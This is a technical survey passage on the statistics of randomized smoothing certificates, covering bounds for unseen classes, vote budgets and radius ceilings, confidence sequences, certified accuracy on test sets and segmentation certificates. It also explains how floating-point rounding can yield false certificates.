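Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, bounded the largest unseen probability without using $K$. The bound is nearly the same as Ota and colleagues' limit for answers that have not yet appeared, which is the smallest $u$ for which $(1-u)^n/u$ is at most the permitted error. Painsky's derivation is different and uses the fact that the largest unseen probability is at most the $r$th root of the sum of the $r$th powers of all the unseen probabilities. Painsky bounds the average of that sum, applies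 Markov's inequality, and chooses the $r$ that gives the smallest bound.

One example in the paper is a New Zealand report of 58 new cancer cases among Māori women and girls under 30. The report distinguished 75 types of cancer, 38 of which did not occur. At the 95% level, the upper limit on the share of any unseen type is 12.6% with the union bound and 8.9% with Painsky's bound, which also remains valid if there are more than 75 types.

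The benefit disappears when there are many votes. For 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound without $K$ is 0.0113 after 1,000 votes, compared with 0.0138 from the union bound. After 100,000 votes, the bound without $K$ is 0.00016 and the union bound is 0.00014. Painsky also gives a numerical method that uses a known $K$ to improve the bound when there are few classes.

None of this enlarges an ordinary certificate. If the vote is unanimous, CERTIFY's lower bound for the winner already limits the combined probability of all other classes to 0.0069 after 1,000 votes. Otherwise, the observed runner-up has more votes than any unseen class and therefore a higher upper bound. Certification is also easier than bounding the unseen classes, because the true runner-up is a fixed class, while the most probable unseen class changes from batch to batch.

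Colombi and colleagues use the observed counts to tighten such bounds. Their model records which categories are present in each sample, such as a patient's mutations, so several can occur at once. Their bound replaces the total number of categories with an effective number that gives little weight to common ones, plus an allowance for estimation error. They also prove that, when the number of categories is known, no universally valid bound has a smaller order than $\ln(K_0/\alpha)/n$, where $K_0$ is the number of unseen categories.

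Even if their formula applied to votes, it would not help much when most classes are rare. In the first photograph, 157 classes have no votes and 35 have two each, so the effective number would be about 197 out of 200. Adding the allowance for error, at a typical setting from their experiments, would bring it above 200.

### Bounds for all classes without counting them

Painsky also combines the bound for unseen classes with separate intervals for the observed ones. When there are more classes than votes, each observed class gets an error share of $\alpha_1/n$, because at most $n$ classes can appear among $n$ votes. The 2022 proof adds up the errors over the classes that appeared, but any of the $K$ classes could have appeared, so it has the same flaw as vote-dependent merging.

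The flaw can matter when the number of classes is very large. With two-sided exact intervals, a class seen once gets a lower limit of about $\alpha_1/(2n^2)$. If there are more than $2n^2/\alpha_1$ equally likely classes, that limit exceeds the true probability of every class seen, so the coverage is zero. For 1,000 votes and $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, this requires more than about 40 million classes. When there are more votes than classes, as in most certification, the method uses $\alpha_1/K$ and the problem does not arise. The work later appeared in a journal as *Confidence Intervals for Parameters of Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2025).

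*Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm* (Kontorovich and Painsky, 2024) gives a similar example for the most popular answer in a survey. Suppose 100 people name their favourite food and more than 4,000 foods are equally popular. The leading food must have at least one vote, so the lower end of its ordinary 95% interval is at least 0.00025. Its true probability is below that, so the interval never contains it.

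They avoid the problem by bounding the largest error over all classes at once, again without using $K$. In a sample of 10,000 American surnames, one of their bounds put every observed share within 1.08 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. The most common name, Smith, had a share of 2.13%. The bound adapts to the observed shares and works well here because no surname is very common.

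A photograph with a clear leader is a less favourable case for the bound. For 10,000 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the main term of the bound for arbitrary probabilities allows an error of 0.028 for every class. If the leader has 46% of the votes, a union bound that divides $\alpha$ among 1,000 classes gives a one-sided margin of 0.024. This margin would exceed 0.028 only with more than 100,000 classes.

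Resampling the observed votes does not reliably solve the problem either. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) tested confidence sets for the rank of a category among 5 to 50 equally likely ones. Exact methods covered the true rank almost every time. A simple bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed shares, sometimes covered it less than 40% of the time, and its coverage approached zero with many categories. The coverage of a more refined bootstrap could fall well below 80% with 20 categories and small samples.

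Bounds that do not depend on the number of classes $K$ are more useful when $K$ is unknown, as with the free-form language model answers that Ota and colleagues certify.

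## How many votes to draw and when to stop

More votes bring the confidence bounds closer to the true class probabilities, but each vote requires another pass through the network. The number of votes also caps the certified radius, however robust the smoothed classifier is at a given image.

### The ceiling on the radius

The best possible result for a certificate is a unanimous vote. If cat has probability $p$, all $n$ votes go to cat with probability $p^n$. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the $p$ at which this equals $\alpha$, so it is $\alpha^{1/n}$, and CERTIFY can never return a radius above

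$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

Goodman's lower limit for the same vote is $n/(n+B)$, where $B$ is 9.55 for a one-sided failure probability of 0.001.

| Votes, all for one class | Largest radius, Clopper–Pearson | Largest radius, Goodman |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | $1.36\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | $2.35\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | $3.10\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | $3.73\sigma$ |
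| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ | $4.28\sigma$ |

For large $n$, the exact bound falls short of one by about $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, which is $6.9/n$ at $\alpha = 0.001$, and Goodman's bound falls short by about $9.5/n$. Reaching the same ceiling with Goodman's formula therefore takes about 38% more votes.

At $\alpha = 0.001$, certifying any radius takes at least ten votes, because nine unanimous votes leave the lower bound below one half. A radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million. The normal distribution's tails are so thin that each further increase in radius requires a lower bound much closer to one. Published curves of certified accuracy against radius often drop suddenly to zero at the largest radius that the number of votes can certify, because all images with unanimous votes have that same certified radius.

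### What a stricter α and a smaller margin cost

As more votes are drawn, the margin between the observed share and its lower bound shrinks faster for a class with nearly all the votes than for one with a moderate share. With $n$ votes, the margin is roughly $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a class whose probability $p$ is well away from 0 and 1, where $z$ is the normal multiplier, and close to $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$ for a class with nearly all the votes. Going from 1,000 votes to 100,000 cuts the margin by a factor of 10 for a class with 64% of the votes, from 0.047 to 0.0047, and by a factor of 100 for a unanimous one, from 0.0069 to 0.000069. The radius for a unanimous class still grows slowly, because $\Phi^{-1}$ turns these small differences near 1 into modest gains.

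A stricter $\alpha$ makes little difference because only its logarithm matters. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so a unanimous result needs twice as many votes for the same radius. With the number of votes fixed at 100,000, the ceiling on the radius falls only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$. For a class whose proportion is in the middle of the range, the same change in $\alpha$ requires 2.4 times as many votes.

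Accepting a wider margin saves far more. In the middle of the range, doubling the margin cuts the votes to a quarter. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, worked out what this does to the radius. They approximate the expected radius as

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(p_A - z\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}}\right),$$

and found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that 10 to 100 times fewer votes commonly reduce the radius by about 20%. The loss depends on the image. If $p_A$ is 0.9, the formula gives $1.26\sigma$ for 100,000 votes and $1.13\sigma$ for 1,000, a loss of 11%. For a unanimous vote the loss is 35%.

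More votes can only bring the bound closer to $p_A$, while a better base classifier raises $p_A$ itself. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, compared the two approaches on one CIFAR-10 image. Averaging 50 similar networks instead of using one raised the expected radius by 191%. Drawing 50 times as many votes from the single network, which takes about as much computation as the averaging, raised it by 28%.

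### Exact coverage from one extra random number

Because counts are whole numbers, the Clopper–Pearson bound usually fails less often than $\alpha$ allows. The gap is largest for probabilities near one. With $n$ votes, the lower bound is at most $\alpha^{1/n}$, so it never fails when the true probability $p$ is above this value. For 100 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound never fails for $p$ above 0.933, a range that contains the most robust images.

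Voráček, in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, removes the waste by adapting an idea that W. L. Stevens published in 1950. The procedure draws one random number $W$, uniform between 0 and 1, and finds the lower bound $L$ that solves

$$P(N > n_i \mid p = L) + W\,P(N = n_i \mid p = L) = \alpha.$$

With $W = 1$ this is the usual bound. Smaller values move the bound up towards the one for the next higher count.

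Randomizing the lower bound makes its coverage exact. For example, with two votes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the usual lower bounds are 0, 0.025 and 0.224 for zero, one and two cat votes. If cat's true probability is 0.5, none of these is too high. The randomized bound is too high only when both votes go to cat and $W$ is below 0.2, which happens with probability $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, exactly the permitted failure rate. Voráček proves that the coverage is exact for every $n$ and $p$, and that no other valid lower bound excludes values below the true $p$ more often.

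For a unanimous vote, the bound is $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$. At the median, $W = 0.5$, the ceiling rises from $2.46\sigma$ to $2.50\sigma$ for 1,000 votes and from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.84\sigma$ for 100,000, about as much as 11% more votes would raise it. Voráček tested the bound on 500 CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma = 0.12$ and published the results as curves, without reporting the average gain. The curves differ most at the largest radii, near the sudden drop. With $\sigma = 0.12$ and 100,000 votes, the median ceiling would rise from 0.457 to 0.461.

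The certificate now depends partly on the random draw $W$, so two people with identical vote counts can report different radii for the same classifier. In one run out of a thousand, $W$ falls below $\alpha$, and a unanimous vote then gives a lower bound of one and an infinite radius. The guaranteed failure rate still holds, because it has always been an average over random draws. Two runs of CERTIFY can already disagree because the votes are random. But redrawing the votes takes minutes of computation, while redrawing $W$ until it is small takes no time and destroys the guarantee. A user should fix $W$ in advance, and can cap the radius at a finite value without weakening the guarantee. The gain is about 1% at 100,000 votes, so many will prefer the usual bound.

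### Why one may not look and then draw more

Drawing a fixed number of votes is wasteful when the decision is easy. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4. Voráček calculates that 1,000 votes would give the wrong answer with a probability of roughly two in a billion, so most of the usual 100,000 votes are unnecessary. A natural approach is to check the result after a few votes and continue only if it is unclear.

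The Clopper–Pearson bound has failure probability $\alpha$ only when it is computed once, from a number of votes chosen in advance. Someone who computes it after 1,000 votes, finds the radius too small, and computes it again after 10,000 has had two chances to get a bound that is too high. The total failure probability can approach $2\alpha$, and it grows with every further computation. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval recomputed after each of ten equal batches misses the true value at least once in about 19% of runs. With no limit on the number of computations, the chance of at least one miss approaches 100%.

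The rule also applies when deciding whether to draw more votes. Seferis and colleagues suggest using their formula after an initial sample to predict how much the radius could still grow, and stopping if the gain would be small. Using this prediction to decide whether to continue, while computing each bound at the full $\alpha$, again means looking at the data twice.

### Looks planned in advance

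The simplest remedy is to plan a few looks and divide $\alpha$ among them. Horváth and colleagues do this for users who need to know only whether an image is robust at a preset radius $r$. After a first sample selects the class, their procedure works in $s$ stages:

1. Draw $n_i$ new votes, where $n_i$ increases sharply from stage to stage.
2. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound with failure probability $\alpha/s$. If it gives a radius of at least $r$, certify the image and stop.
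3. Compute an upper bound on the same class probability. If even this bound gives a radius below $r$, abstain and stop.
4. Otherwise, go to the next stage, or abstain after the last one.

An error in the third step only loses a certificate, so it has its own allowance, $\beta$, separate from $\alpha$.

The stages in most of the experiments had 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes. The last stage has 120,000 votes so that a unanimous vote gives the same bound at $\alpha/4$ as 100,000 votes would at $\alpha$. This takes $\ln(4/\alpha)/\ln(1/\alpha)$ times as many votes, or about 1.2 times as many at $\alpha = 0.001$. The procedure discards the votes from earlier stages, but it could keep them. Each cumulative count is binomial because the stage sizes are fixed in advance, and the union bound does not require the stages to be independent.

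On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $r = 0.25$, 75% of the images finished after the first 100 votes and 3% reached the last stage. The average number of votes fell by a factor of 20 from a fixed 100,000. At $r = 0.75$ the factor was about six. Certifying this radius, which is $3\sigma$, takes about 6,100 votes at $\alpha/4$ even when they are unanimous, so the first two stages could only lead to abstention.

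### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the looks. It gives an interval after every vote, and all the intervals contain the true value together with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$P(L_t \le p \le U_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

A user may therefore stop at any time and for any reason, including that the latest bound looks good.

One way to build such a sequence is with the union bound. Giving every vote its own share of $\alpha$ makes the shares too small, so Voráček recomputes the interval only when the number of votes has doubled. The $k$th interval has failure probability

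$$\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)},$$

and these shares add up to $\alpha$ however long the sequence runs. Between looks, the last interval stays in force. After 65,536 votes, the 17th look has $\alpha/306$, and a unanimous vote gives $3.55\sigma$, compared with $3.71\sigma$ for a sample fixed at that size. The width shrinks like $\sqrt{(\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln\ln t)/t}$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. In the experiments, Voráček recomputed the interval whenever the number of votes had grown by 10%.

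The other construction imagines a gambler for each candidate value $p$ of cat's probability. The gambler starts with one unit of money and divides all of it between "cat" and "not cat" before each vote. A correct bet on cat pays $1/p$ times the stake and a correct bet against it pays $1/(1-p)$ times, so the game is fair if $p$ is the true probability. Let $x_s$ be 1 if vote $s$ goes to cat and 0 otherwise, and let $q_s$ be the fraction bet on cat. The wealth after $t$ votes is

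$$M_t(p) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(\frac{q_s}{p}\right)^{x_s}\left(\frac{1-q_s}{1-p}\right)^{1-x_s}.$$

If $p$ is true, each vote leaves the expected wealth unchanged, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) presents this inequality as the basis for valid inference under arbitrary stopping rules. The sequence therefore drops a candidate as soon as its gambler's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

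To win quickly against a false candidate, the gambler should bet a fraction close to cat's true share. Voráček uses cat's share of the earlier votes, after adding half a vote to each side so that the gambler never stakes everything on one outcome. The bets are the same for every candidate, so a computer needs to play the game only once. The surviving candidates always form an interval, so the computer can find the two ends by binary search.

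With $\alpha = 0.001$, one unit bet against the candidate $p = 0.5$ grows to about 1,270 after 13 unanimous votes for cat, which exceeds the $1/\alpha = 1{,}000$ needed to reject it. A test with a fixed sample size needs ten unanimous votes. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is $3.65\sigma$, compared with $3.81\sigma$ for a fixed sample. Allowing the user to stop at any time therefore reduces the radius by about 4% if they never stop early.

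For most images the user can stop very early. Voráček measured how many votes each method needed, on average, to decide whether CIFAR-10 images were certifiably robust at a given radius:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

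The betting sequence needed 40% to 73% fewer votes than the stages, and 17% to 47% fewer with a retrained network. The width of the betting sequence eventually shrinks more slowly than that of the union-bound sequence, with $\ln t$ in place of $\ln\ln t$, but these decisions end long before the difference matters much.

### Measuring the radius instead of testing it

A preset radius doesn't help someone who wants to know how large a radius an image can have. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) choose the number of votes for each image so that its radius should be at most a set amount smaller than 100,000 votes would give. A pilot sample of 1,000 votes gives a rough interval for $p_A$, and a precomputed table lists how many votes each value of $p_A$ requires. Images with a high $p_A$ get more votes because extra votes enlarge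 their radii the most.

On 500 ImageNet images with $\sigma = 1$ and a permitted loss of 0.05, the adaptive method used 26,000 votes per image on average and cut the running time from 962 minutes to 250. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image got 26,000 votes. With that fixed budget, one image lost 0.35 of its radius. The adaptive method certified 13.4% of the images at a radius of 3.5, while the fixed budget certified none because 26,000 unanimous votes certify only $3.46\sigma$.

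Chen and colleagues count the pilot votes again in the final Clopper–Pearson bound, although those votes determined the sample size. The final count is therefore not binomial with a fixed $n$, and the standard proof of the bound does not cover it. The effect is probably conservative, because a pilot that overestimates the top class's probability usually leads to more votes, which reduce the overestimate. Discarding the pilot votes would make the standard proof apply, but would take about 4% more computation.

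A confidence sequence serves the same purpose with a full guarantee, by drawing votes until the interval is narrow enough. For a width of 0.02 at 99.9% confidence, Voráček's betting sequence needed 47,215 votes on average, and an adaptation of Horváth and colleagues' staged method needed 94,900. Halving the width to 0.01 raised these figures to about 200,000 and 769,000. Stopping early saves much less when the task is precise measurement, because every image then needs many votes.

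### Sequences for all classes at once

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, built a confidence sequence for a whole list of class probabilities. Their applications are online experiments, such as detecting a faulty software release from its error counts before it reaches all users. For a candidate list $p_1, \dots, p_K$, they compute how much better the counts fit an average over alternative lists. If the average gives every possible list equal weight, the ratio is

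$$\frac{(K-1)!\;N_1!\cdots N_K!}{(n+K-1)!}\;\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{-N_i}.$$

For the true list of probabilities, this ratio behaves like the gambler's wealth, so it has at most a chance $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. The lists whose ratios have stayed below $1/\alpha$ form a region, and the lowest and highest probabilities for each class in that region give simultaneous intervals that hold at every sample size. In a simulation with true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the method rejected the list 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after 144 observations at $\alpha = 0.05$.

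Like those of Quesenberry and Hurst, these intervals come from a joint region for all classes and are wider than necessary for a certificate. After 1,000 unanimous votes with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the equal-weight version gives a lower bound of 0.945 and a radius of $1.60\sigma$, while a betting sequence for the leading class alone gives 0.989 and $2.29\sigma$. Other weights can narrow this gap. The method of two shares also works here, with one betting sequence at $\alpha/2$ for a class chosen beforehand and one at $\alpha/2$ for each rival.

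Betting also suits votes on language model answers. In the test by Ota and colleagues, the wealth grows with each vote for the named answer, shrinks with each vote for a rival, and otherwise stays the same. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) drops the requirement to name an answer in advance. Its test starts a separate bet on each answer when that answer first appears, with a share of $\alpha$ that depends on the order of appearance. Sampling stops when the wealth from one bet is large enough to show that its answer's probability exceeds a set threshold. A change of leader before then does no harm, since each answer keeps the evidence it has accumulated.

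### One pass per image

Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling at the time of use by learning from earlier images. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict, from the clean image alone, the vote shares that the noisy copies would give. It then compares the predictions with real Clopper–Pearson bounds on a separate set of calibration images and finds one margin $d$ large enough for nearly all of them. If the network predicts a top share $q$ for a new image, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q-d)$. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing with up to 10,000 votes per image, and after about 100,000 images the savings in computation had made up for the initial sampling and training.

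The margin again caps the radius, because $q$ is at most one. If $d$ were 0.01, no image could have a radius above $2.33\sigma$. The guarantee is also weaker than CERTIFY's, whose failure probability is at most $\alpha$ for every image. This method bounds only the average failure probability over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so it may be wrong every time on some unusual kind of image and still meet its stated rate.

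Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state this trade openly in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. They replace the certificate with a test that needs little computation, such as whether the network's confidence in a noisy copy exceeds a threshold, and use calibration images to set the threshold. The guarantee limits how often, over many future inputs, the test approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. Their proof requires only that the original images, before any attack, resemble the calibration set.

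On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a permitted error of 5%, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 votes certified 70% of the images. The single-pass test accepted 56%, using 50 additional votes to choose the label. Running the full certificate on the images it rejected raised the share to 72%, but also raised the average to 829 passes per image. The test saves the most computation for users who can accept both fewer certificates and a guarantee that holds only on average.

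## From single certificates to certified accuracy on a test set

Papers on smoothing usually report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change shorter than $r$. Researchers estimate it by running CERTIFY on each of $m$ test images and counting the number $Y$ that receive the correct label and a radius of at least $r$. They report $Y/m$, which Cohen and colleagues call the "approximate" certified accuracy. For their ImageNet classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$, it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, or 245 of 500 images.

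The figure is approximate because each certificate can be false with probability up to $\alpha$, and only false certificates can make a classifier look more robust than it is. The figure can also be too low, since CERTIFY sometimes abstains on robust images or gives them a radius that is too small.

### Correcting for false certificates

Suppose that $B$ of the $m$ images do not deserve credit at radius $r$. CERTIFY credits each of them with probability at most $\alpha$, so on average it wrongly credits at most $\alpha B$. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent errors can exceed its average. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the number of wrongly credited images is at most

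$$\alpha B + \sqrt{2B\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)} + \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3}.$$

Cohen and colleagues subtract this from $Y$, replace the unknown $B$ under the square root with $m$, and solve for the number of images that deserve credit. The true certified accuracy on the test set is then at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{Y}{m} - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}} - \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

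For 245 of 500 images, with $\alpha$ and $\rho$ both equal to 0.001, this gives

$$\frac{0.49 - 0.001 - 0.0053 - 0.0046}{0.999} = 0.480.$$

The correction lowers the published figure by about one percentage point, or five images. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, it would be about 0.2 points. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected accuracies for 500 ImageNet images, and the two curves almost overlapped. The correction is small only because $\alpha$ is small; at $\alpha = 0.05$, it would lower 49% to 42%.

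An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly better bound. Among 500 independent certificates with $\alpha = 0.001$, the probability that five or more are false is at most about 0.0002. So with more than 99.9% confidence, at least 241 of the 245 images are correctly counted, or 48.2% of the test set. An image can be wrongly counted at some radius only if its certificate is false. Lowering the whole curve of accuracy against radius by 0.8 points therefore gives a lower bound that holds at every radius at once, whereas the formula from Cohen and colleagues applies to one radius at a time.

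*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* uses the same formula for lists of $k$ labels. The formula is correct, but the paper's appendix misprints the condition, applying the limit $\alpha$ to images that should count toward certified accuracy instead of those that should not.

Both calculations assume that the certificates fail independently, which requires new noise for each image. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that the same batch of noise can be reused for every image in a test set. Each certificate remains valid, but one unlucky batch can make many of them false together. The expected number of false certificates is still at most 0.5, so Markov's inequality limits the chance of ten or more to 5%. We can therefore subtract nine images, or 1.8 points, to get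 a lower bound on certified accuracy, but with only 95% confidence.

Certifying each of the 500 images at $\alpha/500$, as Jia and colleagues did for bagging, ensures that all the certificates hold together with probability at least 99.9%, so the published certified accuracy needs no correction. With 100,000 votes, this stricter level reduces the largest possible radius from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.65\sigma$.

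### The test images are a sample too

The correction concerns only the images in the test set. Anyone who wants to know how the classifier would do on new images must also allow for the choice of those 500. If they are a random sample, the standard error of a 49% share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{500}} = 0.022,$$

which gives a 95% margin of 4.4 percentage points in either direction. Drawing more votes per image does not reduce this margin. Halving it takes four times as many images.

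If each image also gets its own noise, one Clopper–Pearson bound can cover both kinds of error. The number of credited images is then binomial, and 245 out of 500 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 45.2% on the probability that CERTIFY credits a new image. Allowing for false certificates lowers the bound by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Comparisons between two methods on the same images can be more precise, because only the images on which the methods disagree matter. Suppose one method certifies ten more of the 500 images than another. If the methods disagree on only those ten, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven 0.2% of the time. If they disagree on 30 and split them 20 to 10, the probability is 10%. The accuracies differ by two percentage points in both cases, so readers cannot judge from the accuracies alone whether the difference is reliable.

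None of these margins accounts for a change in the kind of image. *Position* argues that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not diverse enough for results on them to predict results on other data.

### Current certified accuracies

Recent accuracies are far higher than those of 2019. Many newer methods put a diffusion model, trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. Together they form the base classifier, so the usual certificate applies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports some of the strongest ImageNet results of this kind. The 2019 column comes from Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$.

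| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 56% |

Gains of 22 to 28 points are too large to come from the choice of test images, even if each test used only 500 images. Both classifiers have a certified accuracy of zero at a radius of 2.

Summary tables often choose the best $\sigma$ separately for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. In 2019, the best ImageNet accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%, with $\sigma = 0.25$. The best at 3.0 was 12%, with $\sigma = 1$, but that classifier reached only 38% at 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does not use the same noise level for every image, and reports strong results at both small and large radii for a modest increase in computation.

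Certified accuracies are comparable only if their radii measure changes to the image in the same way. On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. These radii limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes, not the Euclidean length of the change. The method also estimates the effect of noise from a linear approximation to the network, so its certificates do not depend on vote counts as CERTIFY's do.

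### Two million pixels at once

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian, so a guarantee for the whole image combines a very large number of certificates. Noise nearly always changes a few pixels, so no complete labelling wins a majority and the labelling cannot be certified as a single class. Certifying each pixel and reporting the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel can reduce that radius to zero.

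Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, let the model abstain on unstable pixels. Their procedure, SegCertify, works as follows:

1. Fix a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half, such as 0.75.
2. Use a small first sample of noisy images to choose a class for each pixel.
3. Draw $n$ new noisy images and count the votes for the chosen class at every pixel.
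4. For each pixel, test whether the class probability exceeds $\tau$, with a correction for the number of pixels.
5. Return the labels that pass, all with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, and abstain on the rest.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the returned labels match the smoothed model's outputs and stay the same within that radius. The votes for neighbouring pixels come from the same noisy images and depend strongly on one another, but the union bound holds under any dependence.

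Cityscapes street scenes have 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so at $\alpha = 0.001$ the union bound limits each pixel's failure probability to about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. A pixel with $n$ unanimous votes passes the threshold $\tau = 0.75$ if $0.75^n$ is at most this limit. That takes 75 votes, only three times the 25 needed for one pixel tested alone. At $\tau = 0.95$, each pixel needs 419 unanimous votes. Fischer and colleagues used 100 and 500 votes for these two thresholds. With 300 votes, their certified accuracy fell gradually up to $\tau = 0.92$ and then suddenly, which fits the calculation, since 300 unanimous votes cannot pass a threshold above 0.931.

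They also used Holm's procedure, which is never stricter than the union bound. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose $M$ of the pixels should not pass. When the procedure first reaches one of them, it has passed at most $N-M$ others, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/M$. A false certificate can therefore occur only if one of those $M$ p-values is at most $\alpha/M$, and by the union bound the probability of this is at most $\alpha$.

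In tests on artificial data, Fischer and colleagues found that the advantage of Holm's procedure over the plain union bound grew with the number of labels to certify. Once 90% of the pixels have passed, Holm's procedure tests the rest at ten times the union bound's level, but at $\tau = 0.75$ this lowers the number of unanimous votes a pixel needs by only about eight. A user who can tolerate up to nine wrongly certified pixels gets a similar reduction, because testing each pixel at $10\alpha/N$ keeps the chance of ten or more errors at or below $\alpha$. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the plain union bound.

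On 100 Cityscapes images at half resolution, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.17, SegCertify certified 88% of the pixels with the correct label and abstained on 6%. The base model was 89% accurate, and a model trained without noise was 96% accurate. SegCertify took 76 seconds per image, compared with 0.39 seconds for the base model. SegCertify's accuracy is high partly because it tends to abstain where it would have been wrong.

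### One attack against many labels

SegCertify counts the pixels that are safe when each is considered separately. But an attacker must choose a single altered image, and a change that flips one pixel's label may not flip another's. A collective certificate uses this constraint to prove that more labels stay unchanged.

Suppose ten pixels each depend on a separate region of an image, and flipping any pixel's label takes a change of length at least 0.3 in its region. An attacker with a total budget of 0.6 could flip any one of the labels, so certifying each pixel on its own certifies none of them. But squared lengths add up across regions. Flipping five labels would take at least $5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.45$, which exceeds the squared budget of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so at least six of the ten labels survive any single attack.

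The first collective certificate, published in 2021 and later posted as *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), applied to graph neural networks, where each prediction depends only on a small neighbourhood. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to models that use the whole input but rely mainly on nearby parts. For each region of the output, the method adds little noise to nearby parts of the input and more to distant parts. An optimisation program then finds the largest number of labels that one attack within its budget could flip.

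Ordinary smoothing gains nothing from this calculation. Its certificates are balls around the same image, so a single change of length 0.6 falls outside every ball with a radius below 0.6. The calculation helps when certificates have different shapes for different outputs.

### What the probability statement assumes

The failure probability $\alpha$ is valid only under conditions that the person running the procedure must ensure. The base classifier must classify each noisy copy independently of the previous ones. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another label afterwards, so it would be certified for the first label but then return the second. The developer must also fix the classifier before drawing the noise, because a network tuned on the same draws could return one label for most of them even if that label's probability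 under new noise is not high.

The sampling plan must also be fixed in advance. At $\alpha = 0.001$, rerunning CERTIFY until it returns the desired radius can raise the chance of a false certificate to 9.5% after 100 runs. Stopping early is safe only with a rule designed for it, such as the confidence sequences in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*.

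The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round each sum of a pixel value and a noise value, and the last digits of the result can reveal which pixel value the noise was added to. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits this. It subtracts a fixed number $a$ from its input, adds $a$ back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input exactly. The two are almost always equal when the input is $a$ plus noise, but often differ when the noise was added to another value.

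With $a = 210/255$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 votes, the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.9. But at an input of zero, which is only 0.82 away, class 1 gets 46% of the votes and loses. More votes would make the false certificate larger, because the error comes from the arithmetic.

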